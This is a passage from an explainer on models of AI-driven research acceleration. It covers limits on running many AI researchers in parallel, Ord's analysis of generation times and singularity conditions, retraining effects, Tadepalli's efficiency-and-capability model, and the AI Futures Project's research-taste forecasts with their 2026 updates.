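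The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to have the same ideas. If a hundred researchers in the earlier example all favoured the same ten projects, they would complete only ten projects between them, however well they shared their files. Current AI systems lack variety, and Trammell regards this as a severe limitation. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He predicts that future training methods could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to modify than brains.

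In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell had been more even-handed about which way the copy models err. Large groups of people are inefficient partly because information passes slowly between brains and each person has only a faint idea of what the others are doing. Language, writing and the internet have each reduced this problem. Neural networks could reduce it much further, because a developer can build one integrated mind several times larger instead of hiring several more employees. A constant λ would then be too pessimistic. He concluded that Jones's equation doesn't even work well as a bound, but still thought it useful for forecasts that don't go too far beyond past experience.

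A larger mind would mainly help with coordination, because it would not have to share plans between copies. It would still have to wait for training runs to finish. If coordination is the tighter limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, that number could rise quickly as AI systems grow more capable. If experiment length is the tighter limit, the number will rise only as fast as researchers can shorten experiments or find quicker substitutes.

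Part of the disagreement between Trammell and the copy models depends on what "copy" means. Davidson's copies mostly represent smarter AI, while Trammell's ceiling on coordination applies to literal copies. Trammell agrees that AI instances may become more intelligent, but he treats this as a separate way for automation to speed up research, which his argument does not rule out.

In Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, a laboratory goes from 20,000 to 20 million AI researchers while the software level in Davidson and Houlden's units rises about a trillionfold. A thousandfold rise is the fourth root of a trillionfold one, so a ceiling that grew with a φ of 0.25, far below 0.83, could keep up with the number of copies actually run. Trammell's objection is therefore strongest against forecasts in which most of the gains come from running more researchers, and much weaker against Greenblatt's. It is still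 far from obvious that 20 million researchers could all be useful on one set of chips.

### What happens when laboratories add agents?

AI companies have begun to find out how many agents they can use. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The company evidently found work for many more agents, but the agents' computation can grow 100-fold without producing anything close to 100 times as much useful research.

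*Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, a blog post, describes how the extra work can go to waste. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up a team of AI agents to do machine-learning research. They were very good at carrying out clearly described ideas, but poor at coming up with ideas and designing experiments. They tried variations that made little sense, left out strong baselines, and did not control for training time or compute. One agent reported as a discovery that a larger network makes better predictions, and Karpathy had to point out that a bigger network that trains for longer would be expected to do better.

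Good ideas are the scarce input for agents like these, so the number that can usefully work at once depends on how many ideas a supervisor can supply and how many results the supervisor can check. Adding agents could even slow the team down, because on fixed hardware every pointless experiment takes chips from a useful one, and somebody has to notice that its result is spurious.

This is an anecdote about one team, and the weakness it describes may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well human researchers and Claude models make decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If agents can choose their own experiments, a supervisor's attention no longer limits how many can work at once. However, the comparison concerned individual decisions, and a thousand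 agents with equally good judgement might still all choose the same experiment.

Work divides best when it consists of many pieces that workers can define in advance and check separately. Proof formalisation, rewriting a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can verify, is close to an ideal case. A long proof consists of hundreds or thousands of smaller statements. Once someone has written these down exactly, one agent can prove the last statement while another is still working on the first, because each can assume that the other statements are true. The proof checker then accepts or rejects each piece without anyone reading it. Finished pieces fit together as long as their statements match.

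Some of the work remains sequential even here. Someone has to choose the definitions first, and if one is wrong, the agents may have to redo everything that relied on it. But the mathematicians who wrote the original proof have already done the most sequential part, working out what the steps should be.

AI research has few of these advantages. Researchers can't list next year's discoveries in advance as statements to prove. A new training method may help one network design and harm another, so two improvements that work separately may not work together. Checking a result requires an experiment, which takes time and hardware and often gives a noisy answer. The success of large teams of agents in formalisation therefore shows that agents can share work smoothly when a plan already exists, but it is much weaker evidence that they could divide up the search for a better way to train AI.

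Some jobs in AI research resemble formalisation more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They warn that this could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation needed to build a model, and a large team of agents makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it until someone improves the other one. A laboratory in this position would appear to be using thousands of agents well until the easily divided work ran out.

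The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers a more systematic way to compare agents with people. METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, argued in April that such contests are useful evidence because training a language model is real AI research, and because their public records let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

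In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to illustrate the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. To find it, METR plots how much progress people and agents make for a given amount of money, counting human labour, computation for the agents, and computation for experiments. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement made by people costs very roughly $2,500 in labour.

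Measuring progress against total spending can show whether agents are good value, but it is a poor guide to how many can usefully work at once. A laboratory could spend the same sum on one engineer for a year or on about fifty engineers for a week. Trammell asks how much less the fifty would achieve, but a curve that relates progress only to total spending treats the two options as equal. To find the limit on useful parallel work, researchers have to fix the time and vary the number of workers.

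### Measuring the ceiling

Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate how research progress depends on its inputs. AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive, or run the same trial more cheaply with AI labour in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Because managers have some experience of doubling a team but none of multiplying it by a thousand, their answers would be more useful for estimating λ at the present scale than for locating a ceiling.

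Trammell proposes a test that could cover much larger groups. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT's training more efficient, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. They could then see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They could also repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

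The fixed period matters because a large group may make disappointing progress for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Its members may duplicate one another's work, or they may have already found the easy improvements. Historical data mix these effects, since fields have usually gained researchers and used up easy ideas at the same time. If every group starts from the same program, an experimenter can compare them at the same level of progress and see how much sooner the larger group reached it.

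A hypothetical example illustrates how the test could affect a forecast. Suppose a hundred agents make progress twice as fast as ten, but a thousand are only 5% faster than a hundred. The local value of λ would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.02, which would put the ceiling at around a hundred agents. If the experimenters repeated the test after software had improved tenfold and found that the ceiling had moved to 500, φ would be 0.7, which is too low to sustain an explosion at Davidson and Houlden's middle values. If the ceiling had moved to 800, φ would be 0.9 and an explosion would still be possible. Because small differences in the measurement would change the answer, the experimenters would need many repetitions over a wide range of software quality.

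In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), the paper behind his essay, Trammell also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. Some may be separable, meaning that each gives about the same benefit with or without the others, so different people could have found them simultaneously. Others may work only when combined with earlier improvements, so researchers could probably have found them only in sequence. An experimenter could check by adding each improvement to the original program on its own. If five improvements each save 10% of the training time alone and save 41% together, they are separable. If the fifth saves nothing until the other four are in place, it probably had to come last.

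Both tests need little compute because NanoGPT is small, but a ceiling measured on it is likely to be too high for the research that matters most. Agents can try an idea on NanoGPT quickly, whereas a laboratory may need weeks to test one on a leading model. Another weakness of the historical test is that two improvements may be perfectly separable in the finished program even though the second person got the idea from seeing the first one work.

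## What if each round of improvement takes a minimum time?

In Davidson and Houlden's equations, a better training method speeds up research as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, a laboratory usually has to build the method into a new AI system first, which may take weeks or months of training. AI therefore improves in rounds, and Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He argues that whether progress can become infinitely fast depends mostly on how quickly the generation time shrinks, and hardly at all on how much each round achieves.

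Continuous equations can describe a process that moves in steps if the steps are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, but a smooth curve fits it well enough because each step lasts only a tenth of a second, whereas the steps in AI research can last months.

### When do the rounds add up to infinity?

Ord's model consists of two lists of numbers: the length of each round, and the amount by which capability rises at the end of it. Capability reaches infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, if and only if

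- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time and together raise capability above every finite level.

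A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, even if the gains get much larger each round. Suppose every round takes three months, the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After ten years, capability has grown by a factor with 247 digits, but it is still finite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

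Rounds can even get shorter and shorter, approaching zero length, without producing a singularity. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a hundred rounds take just over five years and a million take more than 14. The total grows without limit. If the lengths fall as 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months.

The result is exact, but it can be a poor guide to which process a forecaster should worry about. Ord compares two extreme cases. In one, the round lengths fall as 1/*n* and each round multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the other, the lengths fall slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, and the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability. Only the second has a singularity. If both start with a capability of 1 and a first round of one year, the second takes about a century to go to infinity. After about two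 years, it has roughly tripled, while the first has reached a number with 620 digits.

### Rounds of two years, one year, six months

The best-known example of shrinking rounds starts from the observation that computers have doubled in speed every couple of years. Suppose AI systems take over designing faster computers, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

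Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because somebody has to manufacture and test the new machines.

| Year | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |

With the minimum, speed settles into doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite. The size of the minimum also matters a lot. If it were one day, speed would reach about 1,000 times its original level just before the end of year 4 and pass a million times about ten days later. Something other than the minimum, such as a physical limit on computers, would have to stop the growth.

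Ord attributes this example to Ray Solomonoff, as do others. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it a "speed explosion" and quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a different feedback loop, which runs mainly through the number of machines. People spend a fixed sum each year on AI systems, which join the community of computer scientists. The larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, so the same sum buys more systems the following year. His equations are

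dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

*c* is the size of the community, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is annual spending. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. *A* is about 0.17, which makes computing costs halve every four years while the community stays its original size. If a year's spending at the original prices could buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, *c* becomes infinite after 4.6 years. This takes 11.1 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

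This is a model of parallel copies, although its hardware is not fixed. Solomonoff had doubts about counting minds this way. In an afterthought, he suggested that two experts in one head would achieve far more than two experts in the same room, because the parts of a large machine can exchange ideas in complete detail.

Serial speed is more prominent in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). In its first model, computers add to the world's knowledge in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies their speed, which gives a singularity. Moravec thought the second assumption too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If speed only rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge,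 and the model again gives a singularity.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these cases. If *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it grows as a double exponential, which is far faster than any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. If the term in brackets is squared, *x* does become infinite in finite time, which is a singularity. With continuous equations, explosive growth without a singularity occurs only in a narrow band between such cases. Ord points out that it becomes the normal case when each round of improvement takes a minimum time.

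Few people have defended the speed example as a forecast. In a 1996 mailing list reply to Yudkowsky, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky called the example an illustration of positive feedback. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, and noted that the example left out any increase in intelligence.

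When progress comes in rounds, faster thinking shortens the thinking time in every round, but extra researchers help only where they can divide the work.

### Putting rounds into the copy model

The following calculation, which is not Davidson and Houlden's own, adapts their median run to illustrate how much the delay might matter. It assumes that research continues throughout each round, but that the AI workforce grows only at the end, when the laboratory releases a new system containing everything discovered so far. The initial speed-up, the falling *r* and the ceiling on software are unchanged.

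| Time between new AI systems | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 35 | 4.4 |
| 1 month | 31 | 3.9 |
| 3 months | 23 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 16 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 11 | 1.4 |

Monthly rounds make little difference, but three-month rounds remove about a third of the first year's progress. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If *r* stayed at 1.2 and software had no ceiling, the original equations would make software infinitely good after 11 months. With three-month rounds, it doubles about 26 times in the first year. If *r* starts at 3.6, ten years of progress take about a year instead of twelve weeks.

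If *r* stays at 1.2, software still improves more in each round than in the last. It doubles about five times in the first round, six in the second, seven in the third and eight in the fourth. The average doubling time therefore keeps falling even though the generation time is constant, which is why Ord warns against confusing the two. A doubling time that shrinks to zero indicates growth faster than exponential, but only a shrinking generation time can produce a singularity. The 11-day first doubling in Davidson and Houlden's forecast doesn't require a new AI system every 11 days. A three-month round that improved software 256-fold would also average about 11 days per doubling.

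The calculation could be wrong in either direction. A new system can't include discoveries made after its training run began, so the real delay may be longer than one round. But laboratories can adopt better prompts, new tools and more efficient ways of running a model without retraining anything, which could shorten the delay.

### The retraining variant

Davidson and Houlden's own treatment of retraining has a much smaller effect. It comes from Davidson's Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which divides AI progress into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long.

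A laboratory can shorten training by giving up some capability. When its researchers double training efficiency, it can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it has to double six times, with the sixth doubling used to shorten training. Davidson estimates that acceleration then takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, software has to double twice.

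The figure of five assumes an *r* of 2.5, which is typical only of the cases in which progress accelerates. At the median *r* of 1.2, software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling makes even less difference.

In the Forethought simulations, allowing for retraining raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 19%, and the chance of three years of progress in one year from 56% to 57%. Retraining is an extra obstacle, but including it probably makes rapid progress more likely because the adjustment also works in reverse. When progress slows as software nears its ceiling, the laboratory can let training runs lengthen again and put the efficiency gains back into better models, so the slowdown is gentler too.

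These results show that a laboratory can keep shortening its training runs without giving up too much progress, if shortening them is possible. They are little help in judging the effect of a minimum training time, because the variant doesn't have one. The median simulation also requires very little shortening, since its peak pace is only a third above its starting pace. More shortening is needed before the simulation begins, because a training run that now takes three months has to take 11 days to keep up with the initial eightfold jump. Davidson and Houlden allow for training time when they estimate the size of the jump, but they do not model how the runs become that short.

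Davidson's note also uses a spreadsheet to model what happens if they don't. The model starts with an AI system that has just finished a 100-day training run, when algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as today. From then on, half the computation goes to research and half to further training. At first the extra training adds little to the 100 days already accumulated, but each day counts for more as the algorithms improve.

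| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to two and a half times as long if the first run takes 30 days, and more than three times as long if it takes 100 days. Davidson attributes the difference from his 20% estimate to how research becomes fully automated. If AI takes over research gradually, laboratories will shorten their training runs along the way, but if it takes over suddenly, the first fully automated laboratory will start with long runs. The spreadsheet still goes to infinity because it adds training to an existing system continuously, so rounds have no minimum length.

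### Can training time go on halving?

Davidson notes that his conclusion depends on being able to divide training among enough chips, and that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. The latency limits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated suggest that dividing training this way becomes difficult. In their formulas, once a run is as short as it can be without wasting chips, halving its length requires cutting its computation by a factor of four instead of two.

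A fourfold reduction takes two doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden count each of those as two software doublings, so the reduction uses up four software doublings rather than one. In their median run, software would have to double 24 times instead of 20 before the pace doubled, which is still a modest delay. If *r* is 3.6, the number rises from about five to about nine, so the delay is proportionally largest in the fastest scenarios.

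Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better training method could take months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding program in seconds, but the fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its surrounding program without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of improvements.

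If rounds have a minimum length, progress depends on how much each round adds. A fixed amount per round leads to linear growth, and a fixed percentage leads to exponential growth. Ord finds exponential growth plausible and describes an explosion in four phases. In the first, progress is exponential at the rate human researchers can sustain. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, so rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. In the third, rounds can't get any shorter, and growth continues at a constant but much higher exponential rate. In the fourth, growth levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capabilities. A model of accelerating growth might fit the second phase very well but fail badly in the third, because the growth rate stops rising.

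### Can measurements reveal an explosion in advance?

The conditions for a singularity concern what happens over infinitely many rounds, so data from a limited period can't show whether they hold. Suppose an AI system's measured capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the equations used in the copy models, growth that keeps accelerating must end in a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capability increases about 310-fold in the first year and never becomes infinite.

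The same reasoning limits what an estimate of *r* can show. Ord counts measurements of accelerating progress as only limited evidence for an explosion, because returns could worsen later, and a process with poor returns now could make up for them later. Measurement errors add to the problem, because growth near the boundary is extremely sensitive to small differences and all available measures of AI capability are noisy. He suggests also tracking how returns change over time and how far generation times can fall. Governments could require leading laboratories to report current generation times, particularly for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

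The choice of measure also matters, because some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, its mean time between failures, a common engineering measure, rises to infinity, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Similarly, unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI system that is better than people at everything, since current methods may not learn well on tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

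### Fast progress without a singularity

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. In his paper, he warns that the absence of a singularity would not make progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stopped accelerating, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, and a laboratory a few months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to several years of progress at the human pace.

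A smaller speed-up may already have happened. The blog post *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a METR study which found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that the company's spending on computation had grown even faster. If so, it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research.

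## What if progress makes AI researchers smarter, not more numerous?

If better software equals more copies, a large enough crowd of weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Davidson answers that most of the "copies" really represent greater ability, but keeps the equation the same. Tadepalli changes the equation so that ability and numbers have separate effects.

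### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computation produces on those tasks. Staff and hardware are fixed, while capability and efficiency depend on the level of AI technology, *A*:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

efficiency = c A^η

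human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

The first line is Jones's equation, with research output *R* in place of the number of researchers. In the other two lines, *c* is a constant, and η (eta) and μ (mu) set how quickly efficiency and capability improve. If η and μ are both 1, doubling technology doubles the work the chips can do on automated tasks and halves the share of tasks that only people can do.

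People and AI are interchangeable within an automated task, but work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another because σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. For example, a laboratory with far more code than it needs and nobody to interpret its experiments will get little done.

The table uses his formula for research output, with his central value of 0.61 for σ. Each entry shows output as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

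| AI labour, relative to the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 999 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output from 4.2 to 5.8, and no further increase can raise it above 5.9. The tasks left to people hold everything else back. (If σ were zero, the limits in the bottom row would be 2, 10 and 100, as in Amdahl's law.)

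Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason. If AI labour is fixed at nine times the human staff, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% does not increase output. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation, and total output cannot exceed the combined output of the people and the AI.

### Why both returns must exceed 1

As technology improves, AI labour grows as A^η, while the limit set by the human-only tasks rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output follows whichever grows more slowly. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both are fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses this with two ratios:

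efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Each corresponds to *r* in the copy models, the first for AI labour and the second for the limit set by people. An explosion requires both to be above 1, and the smaller determines how sharply progress accelerates. Capability returns of 10 would not produce an explosion if efficiency returns were 0.9.

In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks but never reaches zero. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks quickly enough. Because the model assumes only partial automation, it is easier to compare with current data than models that begin with full automation.

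### Turning time horizons into task shares

Nobody can observe *A*, but both returns can be written as ratios of growth rates. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computation AI needs for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

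Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.

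How much work a longer horizon automates depends on how research time is divided between short and long tasks. He estimates this division from 96 of METR's test tasks that have completion times for skilled people. Above four hours, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the horizon leaves people the same fraction of the remaining work. That fraction is about 40%, so each doubling automates about 60% of the work people were still doing.

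Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more training computation, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed. Software alone would then produce 1.3 doublings a year, still enough to cut the human-only share by more than two-thirds. With a σ of 0.61, the limit set by people would rise about 20-fold a year, while research staff grew only 2.4-fold. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

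The estimate extrapolates a long way from little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If the fit includes all tasks longer than an hour, capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which research usually lacks.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests misrepresent real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Tadepalli's model allows for some slowdown, since at his central values capability returns stay above 1 as long as the time horizon doubles in about 15 months or less.

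### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 Monte Carlo simulations. The 95% interval for capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22, even wider than the one for efficiency returns.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that end in an explosion when parameter values are drawn from ranges he chose to span the published estimates. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, since other reasonable ranges would give a different share. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth end in one.

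Even the central estimate of efficiency returns depends on choices that could easily have been different. The rate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which counts only improvements that don't depend on hardware scale. That estimate is about 9% a year, far below the others. Leaving it out raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting both experiment compute and staff as research inputs lowers them to 0.8.

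The safer conclusion is that efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion, since efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations. This comparison does not depend on how fast research effort has grown, because both returns are divided by the same growth rate. It does depend on σ, which nobody has measured for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli takes his value from a model of AI and economic growth.

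In his model, "compute" means only the hardware that runs AI researchers, so the model cannot show whether a shortage of hardware for experiments or training would stop an explosion. It also assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within each task. Under this assumption, first-year students can no longer replace Radford at tasks they cannot do, but if they can choose research directions at all, enough of them will equal someone who does it brilliantly.

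An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count only as more efficient. The efficiency data are of little use for judging such a system, because they track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden doubled their *r* to account for greater ability, but Tadepalli makes no similar adjustment. His central estimate also omits their reductions for fixed hardware, so it is largely a coincidence that his 1.07 is close to their 1.2.

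### A model built around research taste

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, models skill at choosing experiments as the main driver of a takeoff. It calls this skill research taste, which also covers setting research directions and learning from results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting everything into parallel workers, which it calls "a much less natural unit than research taste quality".

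The AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a laboratory's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Hardware can grow throughout, so this is not a compute-constant model, but its central equation also works with hardware fixed:

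research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the laboratory does. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and neither can fully replace the other. Extra AI coders help at first, but each addition helps less as chips for experiments become scarce. Research taste is how much the laboratory gains from each experiment, so better taste speeds up progress even when every chip is in use.

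The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Raising research taste from the median to that level would therefore make research 3.7 times as fast on the same chips. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the same speed-up would take about 80 times as many copies.

Beyond the human range, the AI Futures Model relies on an assumption much like Davidson's. Its figure of 3.7 means that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5, the same number Davidson used in his made-up example. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's, before applying the model's upper limit on taste. Human researchers provide no evidence about whether such experiments exist.

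### Can better taste sustain an explosion?

If AI has taken over all the research, extra coding no longer helps, and hardware is fixed, then taste is the only part of research effort that can grow. If taste doubles *m* times each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m − β), where *S* here means training efficiency. This has the same form as the copy model's equation, with *m* in place of *p*. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

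With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case. The median *r* for taste alone is about 0.8. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, by comparison, each doubling is 11% shorter than the last at the start. But the uncertainty is wide, and the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they do so at least as steeply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

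The newer model is less aggressive mainly because it assumes research taste improves more slowly. There was no direct record of AI systems' research taste, so this assumption is based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Research taste may be a more natural unit than parallel copies, but copies are much easier to count.

A takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because coding and hardware also improve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman taste and uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. With computation growing at current rates, most of its simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. Superhuman taste therefore mainly affects how soon very rapid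 progress arrives, if hardware keeps growing.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier within a year. In December 2025, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2031. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's forecasts only slightly, but added two ways of predicting when AI will automate coding, one based on how much it speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

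The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large an effect by that month had been less than 4%.

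To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, AI already helps research a great deal, which usually means it already has good research taste. In the median simulation, AI had matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast slower, because it implies that AI's effect has been growing less steeply.

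Simpler methods give later dates. If taste continues to improve at its recent pace, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating Anthropic's published levels of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating its employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. After weighing all of this, all of the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

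The filtered forecast depends heavily on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Those simulations may have had the right parameter values. The model's structure may also be wrong, in which case the simulations could match the speed-up in November for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

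METR's estimate is also only indirect evidence about research taste. A laboratory could raise its models' test scores through faster coding, more computation or better-chosen experiments, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it was. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would bear most directly on whether experiments are holding research back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

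### Better choices make shorter chains

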